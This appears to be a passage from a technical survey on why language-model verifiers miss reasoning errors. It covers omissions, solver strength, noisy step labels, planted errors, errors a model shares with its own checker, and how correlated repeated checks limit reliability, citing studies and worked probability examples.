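- Hallucination: they added a plausible detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the description.

Eight hundred people each read one explanation and judged whether its reasoning contained an error. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did the same task. In a further test, a model judged 50 explanations of each kind five times.

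| Error | People who noticed it | Range across six models | Share of repeated calls that caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 39.4% | 30–68% | 28.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 70–94% | 100% |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 50–88% | 95.6% |

In the repeated test, the model caught every contradiction in all five calls, but it caught only 42% of the omissions in at least one call. If each call had an independent 28.4% chance of catching a given omission, five calls would have caught 81% of them at least once. The model was therefore repeatedly missing the same omissions.

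Omissions are harder to notice than contradictions or invented details because there is no particular sentence to object to. The reader has to work out what the argument needs and then see that it is missing. A verifier can catch more omissions if its instructions mention them. The model caught 31% of omissions when the prompt asked only about factual or logical errors, and 79% when the prompt defined the three kinds of error. It wrongly flagged 20% of the sound explanations in both cases. Telling it to look for missing premises raised omission detection to 90%, but also raised false alarms to 50% and lowered detection of the other two kinds. Choosing the best prompt therefore requires knowing which errors to expect.

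People also used the final judgment as a clue to the quality of the reasoning. They noticed 55% of contradictions when the judgment matched the benchmark's label and 82% when it did not. False alarms on sound explanations also rose, from 4% to 27%, so some participants probably objected to the conclusion and assumed the reasoning was faulty. Confident wording made people less likely to report errors, which they did for 40.5% of confidently worded explanations and 50.4% of hedged ones.

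The low figures for omissions may overstate the problem, because leaving out an obvious premise is normal in writing. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have filled the gap themselves and seen nothing wrong. Most disagreements between annotators about whether an explanation was sound concerned a borderline omission.

Verifiers also miss gaps in proofs. In one *Hard2Verify* solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that an equation held in general but proved it for only one input. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 began a proof by cases and left one out. Seed-OSS-36B, used as a verifier, accepted both steps, while the human annotators caught the gap in each.

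### Difficult problems and strong solvers

Hard problems and capable solvers cause different kinds of verifier error. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, studied the effects of problem difficulty and solver capability separately, using 14 open-weight models and GPT-4o as both solvers and verifiers. They collected 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 problems that required reasoning about texts. They measured each problem's difficulty by having every model answer it 64 times and averaging the models' success rates. The verifiers then judged eight responses per problem from each solver, half of them correct where possible, without seeing the answer key.

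Each verifier wrote out its reasoning and gave a single verdict on the whole response. The researchers counted a response as correct if its final answer was correct. These are global checks, so the results apply only indirectly to step-level verifiers.

As problems got harder, τ, the rate at which verifiers recognised correct responses, fell steadily, while α showed no consistent trend. The verifiers' written reasoning suggests a cause. They often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so a mistake in their own solution could lead them to reject a correct response. On hard problems, 39.1% of false rejections contained such a mistake. On *ProcessBench*, however, GPT-4o also found fewer errors in harder problems. This may be partly because *ProcessBench* requires verifiers to identify the exact step where the error occurs, which is harder in a long olympiad solution.

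The solver's ability had a much larger effect on the false acceptance rate, α. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics answers written by Llama-3.1-8B but 83% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. For a fair comparison, Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every solver had answered wrongly at least once. Qwen3-32B comes from the same family as Qwen2.5-72B, so shared tendencies may have contributed, but nearly all verifiers showed a similar increase in all three domains.

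Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to the kinds of errors strong models make. A strong solver may miss a case early on and then reason carefully from that mistake, so its later steps are consistent with each other. A weak solver is more likely to contradict itself or make a visible slip. A separate language model searched the solutions for such surface errors and found fewer as the solvers became more capable. Faulty answer keys could also contribute. A strong solver gives few wrong answers, so any right answers that the key marks wrong would make up a larger share of the answers marked wrong, and a verifier that correctly accepts them would appear to have missed errors.

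*Hard2Verify* offers some evidence from stronger models. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught errors most easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver of the three. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most trouble with its own errors, but GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini 2.5 Pro's, so these results don't establish whether a model is especially likely to accept its own errors.

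Checking can narrow the gap between stronger and weaker solvers. On a set of moderately easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B beat the smaller Gemma2-9B by 10.3 percentage points. The gap fell to 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered both models' responses, because GPT-4o could remove more of the smaller model's errors. On hard mathematics problems, however, using more capable verifiers helped only up to a point, and their average accuracy on correct and wrong responses levelled off at about 65%. The strongest verifier in that study was far behind current models, so the ceiling is probably higher now.

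### Errors that become visible later

A coherent mistake can look fine until its consequences appear. Take a class of 30 pupils with 12 more girls than boys. How many girls are there? A model writes:

1. 30 − 12 = 18 girls
2. 30 − 18 = 12 boys
3. 18 − 12 = 6 more girls than boys

The correct answer is 21 girls and 9 boys. The arithmetic in step 1 is right and the step sounds plausible, so a verifier may accept it. In step 3, the difference of 6 plainly conflicts with the 12 in the problem. A verifier that checks the steps in order may therefore report the first error in step 3, although the mistake is in step 1.

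When a verifier flags a step after the one containing the mistake, that is good enough for a system that only accepts or rejects whole traces, but a system that retries from the flagged step would leave the mistake in place.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, propose a method for tracing errors back to their source. It uses an existing language model without further training, and works in three stages:

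1. For each block of reasoning, the model judges whether the block follows from the problem and the accepted blocks before it. It also judges whether the block is a valid basis for the next one.
2. If a block passes the first test but fails the second, the model splits that block and the next into smaller pieces and checks them again. Some conflicts disappear at this stage because the original blocks were too coarse.
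3. The earliest remaining conflict marks where the error becomes visible. The model then lists up to five suspects from the whole trace, rewrites each one, and checks whether the repair removes the inconsistency. It uses the results to choose the most likely source.

Wang and colleagues prove that the second test in stage 1 can never delay the first alarm, because by definition an extra test can only add alarms. A perfect verifier would not need to look ahead, because a step that does not follow from the problem and the earlier steps is already wrong when it appears. Looking ahead helps real verifiers because they accept wrong steps that sound plausible.

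The gains on natural errors were small. On 400 solutions to grade-school problems from *ProcessBench*, the method found the exact first error more often than a forward-only method with three of the four language models tested, by 1.0 to 5.8 percentage points. It did no better with the fourth. With the model that showed the largest gain, it also accepted fewer correct solutions, 90.7% instead of 97.4%.

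Looking ahead helped more with 450 medical traces, half of which contained planted errors. It found 8.4 to 14.7 percentage points more of the errors than forward-only checking, but still located only 27% to 42% of them. With three of the four models, it also rejected 8 to 11 percentage points more of the correct traces. An arithmetic task whose length can be adjusted gives the most direct support for the idea. Looking ahead made results slightly worse on the shortest version but raised the score from 46.6% to 56.5% on the longest, where an error had more steps to spread through.

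Noticing an inconsistency was not enough to find its source. With Qwen2.5-32B, the full method found 68.1% of first errors in the *ProcessBench* solutions. Without the final choice among suspected steps, it found 44.9%, fewer than a version with none of the three additions.

### Labels that measure recovery

A verifier can also learn to accept wrong steps if its training labels come from sampled continuations, because those labels measure whether continuations from a step reach the right answer, not whether the step is correct. A soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. A hard label is 1 if at least one continuation does, and 0 otherwise.

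Both kinds of label depend on the model that writes the continuations. Suppose a step is wrong, but the model notices and recovers in 20% of its continuations. With eight continuations, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8⁸ = 83%

so the wrong step will probably receive a hard label of 1. Now suppose a step is correct, but the rest of the problem is so hard that each continuation succeeds only 5% of the time. All eight fail with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%, and the correct step then receives a 0. A stronger model recovers from more mistakes, so it mislabels more wrong steps as correct. A weaker model mislabels more correct steps as wrong.

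A process reward model trained to predict whether a partial solution will still reach the correct answer is useful for deciding which one to continue, but it can also accept a false step. In an example from Xie and colleagues, such a model gave 88.9 out of 100 to a step claiming that 481 is prime, although 481 = 13 × 37.

Xie and colleagues try to clean up the labels in two stages. First, a language model reads the successful continuations and looks for later steps that correct the one being labelled. Continuations that contain such a correction no longer count as evidence for the step, which addresses wrong steps with good labels. Second, they train a process reward model on the filtered labels and use it to rescore the training steps. Where the score differs from the label by more than a set threshold, the score replaces the label. They then retrain, repeating the process three times with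 lower thresholds. This stage can also fix the labels of correct steps whose continuations all failed.

The test used 128,000 traces with about a million steps. The average F1 on *ProcessBench* rose from 30.4 with the original labels to 44.3 with the filtered ones and 57.4 after the repeated training. Most of the improvement came from finding more errors. On grade-school problems, the share of first errors found rose from 33.2% to 65.5%, while the share of correct solutions accepted rose only from 92.7% to 95.1%. The score for the claim about 481 fell from 88.9 to 35.8. Another process reward model of the same size, trained on about twelve times as many traces, had an average F1 of 73.5.

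The second stage relies on the verifier being right more often than the labels it overrules. Xie and colleagues justify this by saying that little noise remains after filtering, but their own comparison with human labels casts doubt on that. For the model that wrote the continuations in their training data, filtering raised agreement with the human labels only from 66.5% to 69.3%. The human labels, which come from PRM800K, also contain errors, and these may account for some of the disagreement. Still, the *ProcessBench* results show that the replacements helped overall. But they cannot correct a mistake the verifier makes confidently, because the verifier's score then becomes the label.

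### Why planted errors can mislead

Researchers often plant errors in correct traces so that they know each error's location and type. For PRMBench, a 2025 benchmark for step-level verifiers, a language model inserted errors into correct solutions from PRM800K. Pandit and colleagues object that planted errors may not resemble the ones models make on their own.

An error planted in a correct solution can be easier to catch than a natural one, because the later lines are left unchanged and may contradict it. A strong solver that makes a mistake goes on to write steps consistent with it. Chi and Wang reduce this problem by starting with a formally verified chain of reasoning, changing one step and recomputing everything after it from the false result. For most kinds of planted error, a logic program confirms that the changed step does not follow from the earlier ones. The errors still come from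 a fixed set of templates, and Chi and Wang acknowledge that these may not cover the range of natural errors.

Training on these traces transferred only weakly to natural errors in mathematics. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 synthetic examples raised its average F1 on *ProcessBench* from 4.1 to 19.2. The change of subject from logic to mathematics may explain part of the weak transfer, so the result does not isolate the effect of moving from planted to natural errors.

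The share of errors a verifier catches also depends on the mix of error types. At the detection rates from the repeated test in *Critical or Compliant?*, a verifier would catch 75% of errors if omissions, contradictions and hallucinations were equally common, but 56% if 60% were omissions and the rest were split evenly. Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify errors in unedited explanations by six models, and omissions were the most common kind, so the 75% figure probably overstates detection in practice.

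Planted errors can be harder to catch than natural ones. A deleted sentence may leave an argument that most readers consider complete, and the planted medical errors were much harder to locate than the natural errors in grade-school arithmetic. A more serious problem is that planted errors don't have the causes that lead the solver to make its own mistakes. A model that plants a false percentage in a solution may be able to calculate the right one, so a test with planted errors can miss misconceptions that the solver and the verifier share.

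## How a mistake and its check can share a cause

A verifier can miss one kind of mistake far more often than its average error rate suggests. Suppose it accepts 30% of wrong steps overall, but nearly all steps that try to undo a discount by adding the same percentage to the reduced price. It would then be of little use for checking a solver that often makes that mistake. A solver and a verifier may fail together because they learned the same misconception, relied on the same faulty source or misread the problem in the same way.

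### Four correlations

Two events are positively correlated if each is more likely when the other happens. "Correlated errors" in model reasoning can refer to any of four pairs of events.

| Correlation between | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in different steps of one trace | A wrong price in step 1 makes the totals in steps 2 and 3 wrong. | Detection may become easier. |
| The solver's error and the verifier's miss | Both treat a 20% increase as the reverse of a 20% discount. | The verifier misses the errors this solver tends to make. |
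| Repeated verdicts of one verifier | A model accepts the same wrong step on every call. | Asking again adds little. |
| The misses of different verifiers | Models from two companies accept the same wrong step. | A second verifier adds little. |

A wrong value in one step often causes errors in later steps of the same trace, which can make the flawed trace easier to catch. Suppose a verifier has an independent 50% chance of catching each error. A trace with one error passes half the time, while a trace with five errors passes only when the verifier misses all five, which happens about 3% of the time.

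This advantage exists only when a later step conflicts with something the verifier can see. In the problem about the class of 30 pupils, the wrong number of girls led to a difference of 6 where the problem gave 12. Steps 2 and 3 of the jacket trace only carry the wrong price forward, so a step-by-step verifier has no new chance to detect the mistake.

The correlation between a solver's errors and a verifier's misses is harder to measure. A verifier can miss an error only where there is one, so researchers have to compare errors from different solvers. They test whether the verifier accepts one solver's errors more often than equally hard-to-spot errors from other solvers. A high α does not establish this, because a lenient verifier might accept 70% of errors from every solver alike.

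When one verifier repeats its verdict, we may also learn nothing about what a second verifier would decide. In Park and colleagues' study, the model that judged moral explanations kept missing the same omissions when it reread an explanation. Another model might be just as consistent but miss different omissions.

### Misconceptions, misreadings and wrong sources

A misconception from training data can affect both how a model solves a problem and how it checks an answer. If a car drives to a town at 60 km/h and returns by the same road at 40 km/h, its average speed is 48 km/h, because it spends longer on the slower leg. A model that has learned to average the two speeds will answer 50, and may accept 50 from another solver for the same reason. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) suggest that common misconceptions in training data may explain why models repeat certain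 wrong answers, but they did not test this.

A misreading can pass from the solver to the verifier through the trace. For example, a problem might say that Ann is 10 and Tom is twice as old as Ann was last year. If the solver restates this as "Tom is twice as old as Ann", it gets 20 instead of 18. A verifier that relies on this restatement will find the multiplication correct. Rereading the original problem could expose the mistake. But if the problem itself contains a false premise, every verifier that reads it receives the same premise.

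Anchoring is a tendency to judge in favour of whatever answer is shown. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found an example in Phi-4-Multimodal, a Microsoft model that answers questions about images. They took 255 questions with two different answers each and asked the model to judge each answer separately. It accepted both answers for 187 of the questions. For 68 of the 255, the two answers were "yes" and "no", and the model accepted both for 63 of them.

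A wrong document can mislead even a careful verifier. Suppose a solver takes a museum's opening hours from an outdated web page. The verifier searches for the hours, finds the same page and confirms the answer. It has read the page correctly, and a more capable model or a human relying on that page would also confirm the answer. The verifier would need a different source to find the error.

### Tests that repeat the program's mistake

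Software offers some of the clearest measurements of shared causes, because running a test shows whether it catches a fault. *Verification Trap* (2026) studied models that wrote programs and tests under a false premise, for example that an input list was already sorted. If the tests use only sorted lists, they cannot reveal that the program fails on unsorted ones.

The false premise reduced the share of tests containing a list that contradicted it. That share fell by 9.6 percentage points for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, 12.9 points for one with 14 billion and 18.9 points for one with 32 billion. The larger models were affected too, but three sizes of one model family are too few to establish a trend.

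On one problem, a program that stopped at the first even number scored higher on the model-written tests than a program that scanned the whole list, but the second program did better on hidden tests. Both were among the same 64 candidates, and the system chose the worse one because of its own tests.

A model can also repeat a program's mistake because it has seen the program. To measure this, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (*On the risk of coding before testing*, 2026) collected faulty programs that five language models had written for tasks from three programming benchmarks. They left out the most obvious faults and kept the hardest remaining one for each task. Models then wrote tests, either from the task description in a fresh conversation or in a conversation that already contained the faulty program. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed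 on a correct one.

Tests written from the description alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with 14% for tests written after the code. When the code was in the prompt, adding the task description raised detection by only 1.9 percentage points on average, so the models seem to have relied mainly on the code. Asking them to reason step by step before writing the tests did not remove the effect.

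Most test suites ran well over 90% of the program's lines, and the tests written after the code were neither fewer nor less thorough by this usual measure. Tests written from the description alone detected the most faults, even though they often ran the faulty behaviour less frequently than the other tests. This suggests that many tests written after the code reached the fault but recorded the wrong output as the expected one. Konstantinou and colleagues consider this likely, though they did not check the expected outputs directly.

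Even with the code hidden, 75% of the faults went undetected. The faults were deliberately hard, and a model that misreads a description while programming may misread it again while testing.

*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) counted individual tests instead of faults. Of the tests that models wrote when given buggy code, only 2.98% failed on that code and passed on the fixed version. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, tended to write more tests that confirmed the bug when given buggy code, and more useful tests when given the fixed code.

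A check can still catch errors that share its origin. According to *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025), model-written tests miss bugs in human-written code far more often than bugs in model-written code. Models' errors cluster around similar patterns, and model-written tests tend to target those patterns. This is compatible with own-error dependence, which compares a model's errors with those of other models, not with those of people.

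### Own errors in medical image questions

Jin and colleagues built VeriMap, an audit of how well models check their own answers to questions about medical images. They tested six small open-weight models on five datasets. Each model answered the questions and then, in a fresh conversation, judged whether its answer was correct. The fresh conversation included the image, the question and the answer, but not the answer key.

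On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. The published averages imply that they also accepted a little over 80% of their correct ones, so acceptance was weak evidence that an answer was right.

The high α could simply reflect leniency. To separate leniency from own-error dependence, Jin and colleagues had all six models judge every wrong answer from all six, without revealing which model had written it. This gave 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 wrong answers. They then fitted a statistical model in which several influences add up:

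log-odds of acceptance = verifier's leniency + how acceptable the answering model's errors are + dataset effect + own-error effect

The model also allows for differences between questions. The odds are the chance that the verifier accepts divided by the chance that it rejects. An odds ratio of 2 for the own-error effect means the odds double when the verifier wrote the wrong answer itself.

All six models showed own-error dependence, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. Suppose a model has a 60% chance (odds of 1.5) of accepting a given wrong answer from another model. If it had written that answer itself, an odds ratio of 2.32 would raise the chance to 78%, and one of 8.53 to 93%.

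Some of this may come from a general preference among models for their own answers, right or wrong. In a test with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, models favoured their own wrong answers by an average of 17.6 percentage points and their own correct answers by 10.5. The average difference of 7.1 points was statistically significant, but the difference varied widely across models. MedGemma, the model with the odds ratio of 8.53, favoured its own correct answers slightly more than its own wrong ones. For that model in particular, the high odds ratio is weak evidence of a specific difficulty in recognising its own errors.

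A model can prefer its own answers without recognising its own style. If it checks an answer by solving the question again and looking for a match, it will tend to accept its own answers, whether they are right or wrong.

Jin and colleagues tested how often models repeat an error when they answer a question again without seeing their first answer. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer matched the original error or was compatible with it. In a stricter rescoring of 1,503 wrong answers, 8.3% of the second attempts were correct, 75.7% repeated the error and 16.0% gave a different or unresolved answer. Anchoring can't fully explain the repetition, because the first answer was hidden. Some repetition follows from the question format, since two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question must be the same. But models corrected fewer errors on open questions (7.3%) than on questions with two possible answers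 (13.9%).

### The correction loop and the repair

The models' acceptance of their own errors also undermined self-correction. Jin and colleagues ran a loop in which a model answered a question, a fresh copy judged the answer, and the model received the verdict and explanation before trying again. After up to five turns, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and the copy had approved them. The loop corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of the initially wrong answers. Overall accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% because the loop also turned some correct answers into wrong ones.

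Jin and colleagues then designed a repair, MirageCheck, that replaces the general question "is this answer correct?" with a narrow one. It rechecks only answers that the verifier has accepted:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing the accepted answer. It then compares the two answers, without the image, and writes a neutral question about what would distinguish them.
2. A fresh copy sees the image and the neutral question, but neither answer, and records what it observes.
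3. Another fresh copy receives the observation and both answers in random order, and picks the answer that the observation supports. The original answer stands only if the copy picks it.

Suppose the accepted answer places a shadow in the left lung and the second answer places it in the right. The neutral question is which lung contains the shadow. The second answer helps define the test but doesn't count as a vote against the first.

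An early version of this check withdrew approval from 23.9% of wrongly accepted answers and 12.1% of correctly accepted ones. The full procedure lowered the average α from 71.0% to 39.5% in one of the paper's two results tables and to 44.8% in the other. The tables imply that τ fell from just over 80% to between 62% and 64%. On one dataset, withdrawing the same number of approvals at random gave a worse balance between α and τ, so the improvement did not come only from greater strictness. The procedure needed about nine model calls per question on two of the datasets.

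In the correction loop, the repair kept accuracy at 41.3%, so it prevented the loop from doing harm but produced almost no net gain. The share of initially wrong answers that ever led to a false acceptance fell from 87.7% to 42.7%. However, the repair failed for MedGemma on three of the five datasets, where false acceptances increased.

### How far the medical results apply to text

Jin and colleagues did not test text-only reasoning, so the 71.0% figure should not be applied to it. Even among image questions, the five models they compared accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical images than on general ones. All the models in the audit were small, and the standard prompt asked for a verdict with a brief explanation. The verifiers judged final answers, not steps.

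Some answers to text problems are much easier to check than to find. For example, a verifier can check a solution to an equation by substituting it, without solving the equation again. Many medical image questions have no such shortcut, so to catch an error, the verifier has to find the detail in the image that the solver missed.

Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers of mathematical solutions often worked out an answer themselves and compared it with the proposed one. A verifier that does this will accept a wrong answer if it makes the same error itself.

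Tan and colleagues provide further evidence from text-only questions about science and trivia. They sampled 15 answers to each question in addition to the model's main answer. They called a wrong main answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples had the same meaning. They tested whether several detection methods could tell wrong answers from right ones. In one method, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "True".

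A common score for such methods is the chance that they rate a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing scores 50%. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, the score for asking the model was 76% when its errors varied between samples and 63% when it repeated the same error. This score also fell in each of the other seven combinations of model and dataset. The score for comparing the samples with one another fell further, from 88% to 46%, because repeated wrong answers look like confident right ones. A model is therefore worse at recognising the errors it makes most consistently. This supports a link between solving and checking in text, although the tests did not compare a model's own errors with those of other models.

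MirageCheck's central idea also has a simple counterpart in text. In the jacket problem, applying the stated discount to the two proposed original prices, $144 and $150, shows which is right, whereas solving the problem again may repeat the mistake of reversing the discount incorrectly.

### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

A model may accept its own error because it doesn't know better, or because it fails to use what it knows. To separate these explanations, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) presented the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. One model corrected a user who proposed 3 as the answer to 1 + 1, but when its own reply contained the same mistake, it stopped without correcting it.

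Tsui, an independent researcher, defined the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer to very simple questions 99.7% of the time when the error came from the user, but 42.7% of the time when the error was in its own reply. The blind spot, which is the relative loss in accuracy, was 57%. Across 14 open-weight models without extended reasoning, it averaged 64.5% over three sets of questions. This doesn't mean that the models missed 64.5% of their own errors.

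Because the question and the error were the same in both conditions, missing knowledge can't explain the gap. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui also trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, which reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Ordinary training examples rarely show a writer noticing and fixing a mistake, which may be why models seldom do it unprompted.

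Models trained for extended reasoning had little or no blind spot. Qwen3-14B, which can run with or without extended reasoning, reached the right answer after an error in its reply 11.7% of the time without it and 84.3% with it. Adding "Wait" raised its accuracy without extended reasoning to 86.8%. Most leading models now use extended reasoning, so the 64.5% figure probably overstates the problem for them.

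These errors were planted in the replies, and natural errors gave a very different result. When Tsui presented models' own uncorrected errors as coming from the user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models had the knowledge needed to catch those errors in their own replies but had not used it. They may have missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge, held a misconception or failed to apply what they knew even to a user's error.

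Jin and colleagues' results fit this second explanation. Their verifiers worked in fresh conversations and were not told who had written an answer, so the errors were no longer part of the model's own reply. The verifiers still favoured their own errors, and solving the problems again corrected only 8.3% of those errors. Moving an error into a new conversation can therefore remove Tsui's blind spot without correcting a shared misconception or a perceptual mistake.

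Supplying the missing fact doesn't always help either. In a small experiment, Jin and colleagues asked five models to judge claims about which half of an image a marked region lay in (left or right, upper or lower). Without help, the models were right in 48.3% of cases. When the prompt included the coordinate that settled the question, they were right in 57.3%, so they often failed to use the fact even when they had it.

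Each explanation accounts for some errors. A model that slips on 1 + 1 but can usually add it correctly may need only a prompt to recheck its answer, but one that consistently miscalculates an average speed as 50 km/h needs a new fact or a different method.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

If shared causes affected only one model at a time, a second model could catch what the first one missed. Two 2025 studies seem to disagree about how often models share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that different models often give the same wrong answer, whereas Tan and colleagues found that self-consistent errors rarely overlap between models.

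Kim and colleagues analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. They compared 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford University's Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would match 33% of the time. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choices.

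Part of this agreement probably comes from the questions, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when the models came from different companies. One reason may be that accurate models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors are mostly on questions with a tempting wrong option.

These figures matter for a verifier that solves a question itself and accepts any matching answer. Suppose it fails half of the questions the solver fails, and gives the solver's wrong answer on 60% of those. It then accepts 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the solver's errors. Kim and colleagues simulated such judges by using one model's answers as the key for grading others. The judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they counted shared errors as correct. They understated the accuracy of stronger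 models because they sometimes marked correct answers wrong.

Tan and colleagues' claim about limited overlap rests on one published comparison. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. Kim and colleagues' comparison differs in several ways that could explain the different results.

The answer format makes some difference. The models in Tan and colleagues' study wrote free-text answers, which leave far more room for different mistakes than three wrong options do. The two leaderboards show how much the number of options can matter. An agreement rate can be adjusted for chance as

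(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

This gives 0.40 for Helm and 0.34 for the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options. The raw figures, 60% and 42%, are much further apart. The models and questions also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

The type of task is a less likely explanation, since both studies mainly tested knowledge rather than long chains of reasoning. Similarities between related models don't explain much either. Kim and colleagues' leaderboards included many related models, but for two models of average accuracy with different makers and designs, their statistical analysis predicts an agreement rate of about 40% on the Hugging Face leaderboard, close to the overall 42%.

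The choice of measure could account for the whole gap. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, and compared one answer from each. Tan and colleagues counted every question on which the first model made a self-consistent error, including those the second model answered correctly. They also required the second model to repeat the same error consistently. Suppose the second model gets 40% of these questions wrong, gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those, and repeats it in every sample 40% of the time. The overlap is then

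0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 9.6%

The 60% is Kim and colleagues' figure for Helm, and the two 40% figures are invented. The calculation shows that both findings can be true, but it doesn't establish the actual rates.

Neither overlap figure comes from asking one model to judge another's answer. A model that would never produce a particular wrong answer may still accept it from another source. Phi-4-Multimodal, for example, approved both "yes" and "no" as answers to the same question.

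## What repeated checks add when their errors are correlated

A common way to strengthen an unreliable verifier is to run it several times and return an answer only if every run accepts it. The extra runs help only if they catch errors that the first one missed, and a verifier that accepts a wrong answer because of a misconception will probably accept it again. Reliability here means the chance that an answer is correct once every check has accepted it, and probability theory gives the effect of extra runs on it.

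### One check

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets half of them right. A verifier with τ = 90% and α = 30% accepts 450 of the correct answers and 150 of the wrong ones, so reliability is 450/600, or 75%. The odds of a correct answer (the ratio of correct to wrong answers) rise from 1 to 3, a factor of τ/α = 0.9/0.3.

The same reasoning works for any numbers. If a share *p* of answers is correct, a share *p*τ is both correct and accepted, and a share (1 − *p*)α is wrong and accepted. Dividing the first by the second gives Bayes' rule in the form of odds:

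odds after acceptance = *p*/(1 − *p*) × τ/α

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) builds a theory of reliable problem-solving on this formula. A verifier with τ equal to α leaves the odds unchanged. If τ is lower than α, the verifier is more likely to accept a wrong answer than a correct one, and a system could use it by reversing its verdicts. Reliability also depends on the starting odds. If only 1% of answers are correct, multiplying the odds by 3 raises reliability to just 2.9%.

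Measured values of α vary widely. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026), a study from the company AltSlate Labs, used GPT-4o-mini to judge Qwen2.5 models' solutions to grade-school problems. GPT-4o-mini accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest model and 55% of those from a 14-billion-parameter model. On harder problems, it accepted 42% of the wrong answers from a 7-billion-parameter model, while the stronger GPT-4.1 accepted about 5%.

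### Independent checks

Now let *k* checks judge the same answer. If they are independent, they all accept a correct answer with probability τ^*k* and a wrong one with probability α^*k*, so

odds after *k* acceptances = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (τ/α)^*k*

Every check multiplies the odds by the same factor. With *p* = 0.5, τ = 1 and α = 0.3, six checks are enough for 99.9% reliability.

*Maestro Order* (Aksu, 2026) simulated a system that uses this rule. Reliability rose from 55% to 98% with two checks and to 99.9% with four, matching the formula for τ/α = 6. The verdicts came from a probability model, not from language models, so the simulation illustrates the formula but does not test whether real checks are independent.

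Independence is a strong condition. It requires that, when an answer is wrong, one check accepting it doesn't change the probability that the next check will too.

### Why later checks catch fewer errors

Suppose a verifier checks 100 wrong answers twice, and its average α on them is 30%. If each answer independently has a 30% chance of passing each check, about 30 pass the first check and about 9 pass both. But if 70 of the answers are obviously wrong and never pass, while the other 30 always do, the second check lets through the same 30 as the first.

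Real verifiers probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, covers the whole range by giving each wrong answer its own α. A wrong answer passes *k* checks with probability α^*k*, and averaging over all wrong answers gives the share that survives. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer (τ = 1), then

odds after *k* acceptances = prior odds / average of α^*k*

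The average of α^*k* is never smaller than the *k*th power of the average α, so for a given average α, variation between errors can reduce the benefit of repeated checks but never increase it.

The result for two checks takes only a few lines. Let half of all answers be correct, the average α be 0.3 and the verdict correlation ρ be 0.3. The covariance of two verdicts on the same wrong answer equals the variance of α, and ρ is that covariance divided by the variance of a single verdict, 0.3 × 0.7. Therefore:

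- variance of α = 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063
- average of α² = 0.3² + 0.063 = 0.153
- reliability = 1 / (1 + 0.153) = 0.867

With independent checks, the average of α² would be 0.09 and reliability would be 0.917.

The second check catches a smaller share of errors than the first because the first has already removed most of the easy ones, leaving those the verifier is most likely to miss. Out of 1,000 wrong answers, 300 (30%) pass the first check, and 153 of those (51%) pass the second. The errors that reach a third check are even harder to catch.

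Going beyond two checks requires an assumption about how α is distributed. Han uses a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*. Its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and ρ = 1/(*a* + *b* + 1), so a mean of 0.3 and a ρ of 0.3 give *a* = 0.7 and *b* ≈ 1.63. An error that has passed *j* checks then passes the next with probability (*a* + *j*)/(*a* + *b* + *j*). The last column of the table follows from this formula.

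| Checks | Reliability, independent | Reliability, ρ = 0.3 | Remaining errors that the last check catches, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.769 | 0.769 | 70% |
| 2 | 0.917 | 0.867 | 49% |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.953 | 26% |
| 10 | 0.999994 | 0.982 | 14% |

After ten checks, about one accepted answer in 56 is wrong, whereas the independence formula predicts one in 170,000. Reaching 99.9% reliability would take about 64 of these correlated checks, compared with six independent ones. A better verifier would need far fewer checks. One check with an α of 5%, like GPT-4.1's in the AltSlate study, removes about as many errors as five of the checks in this example.

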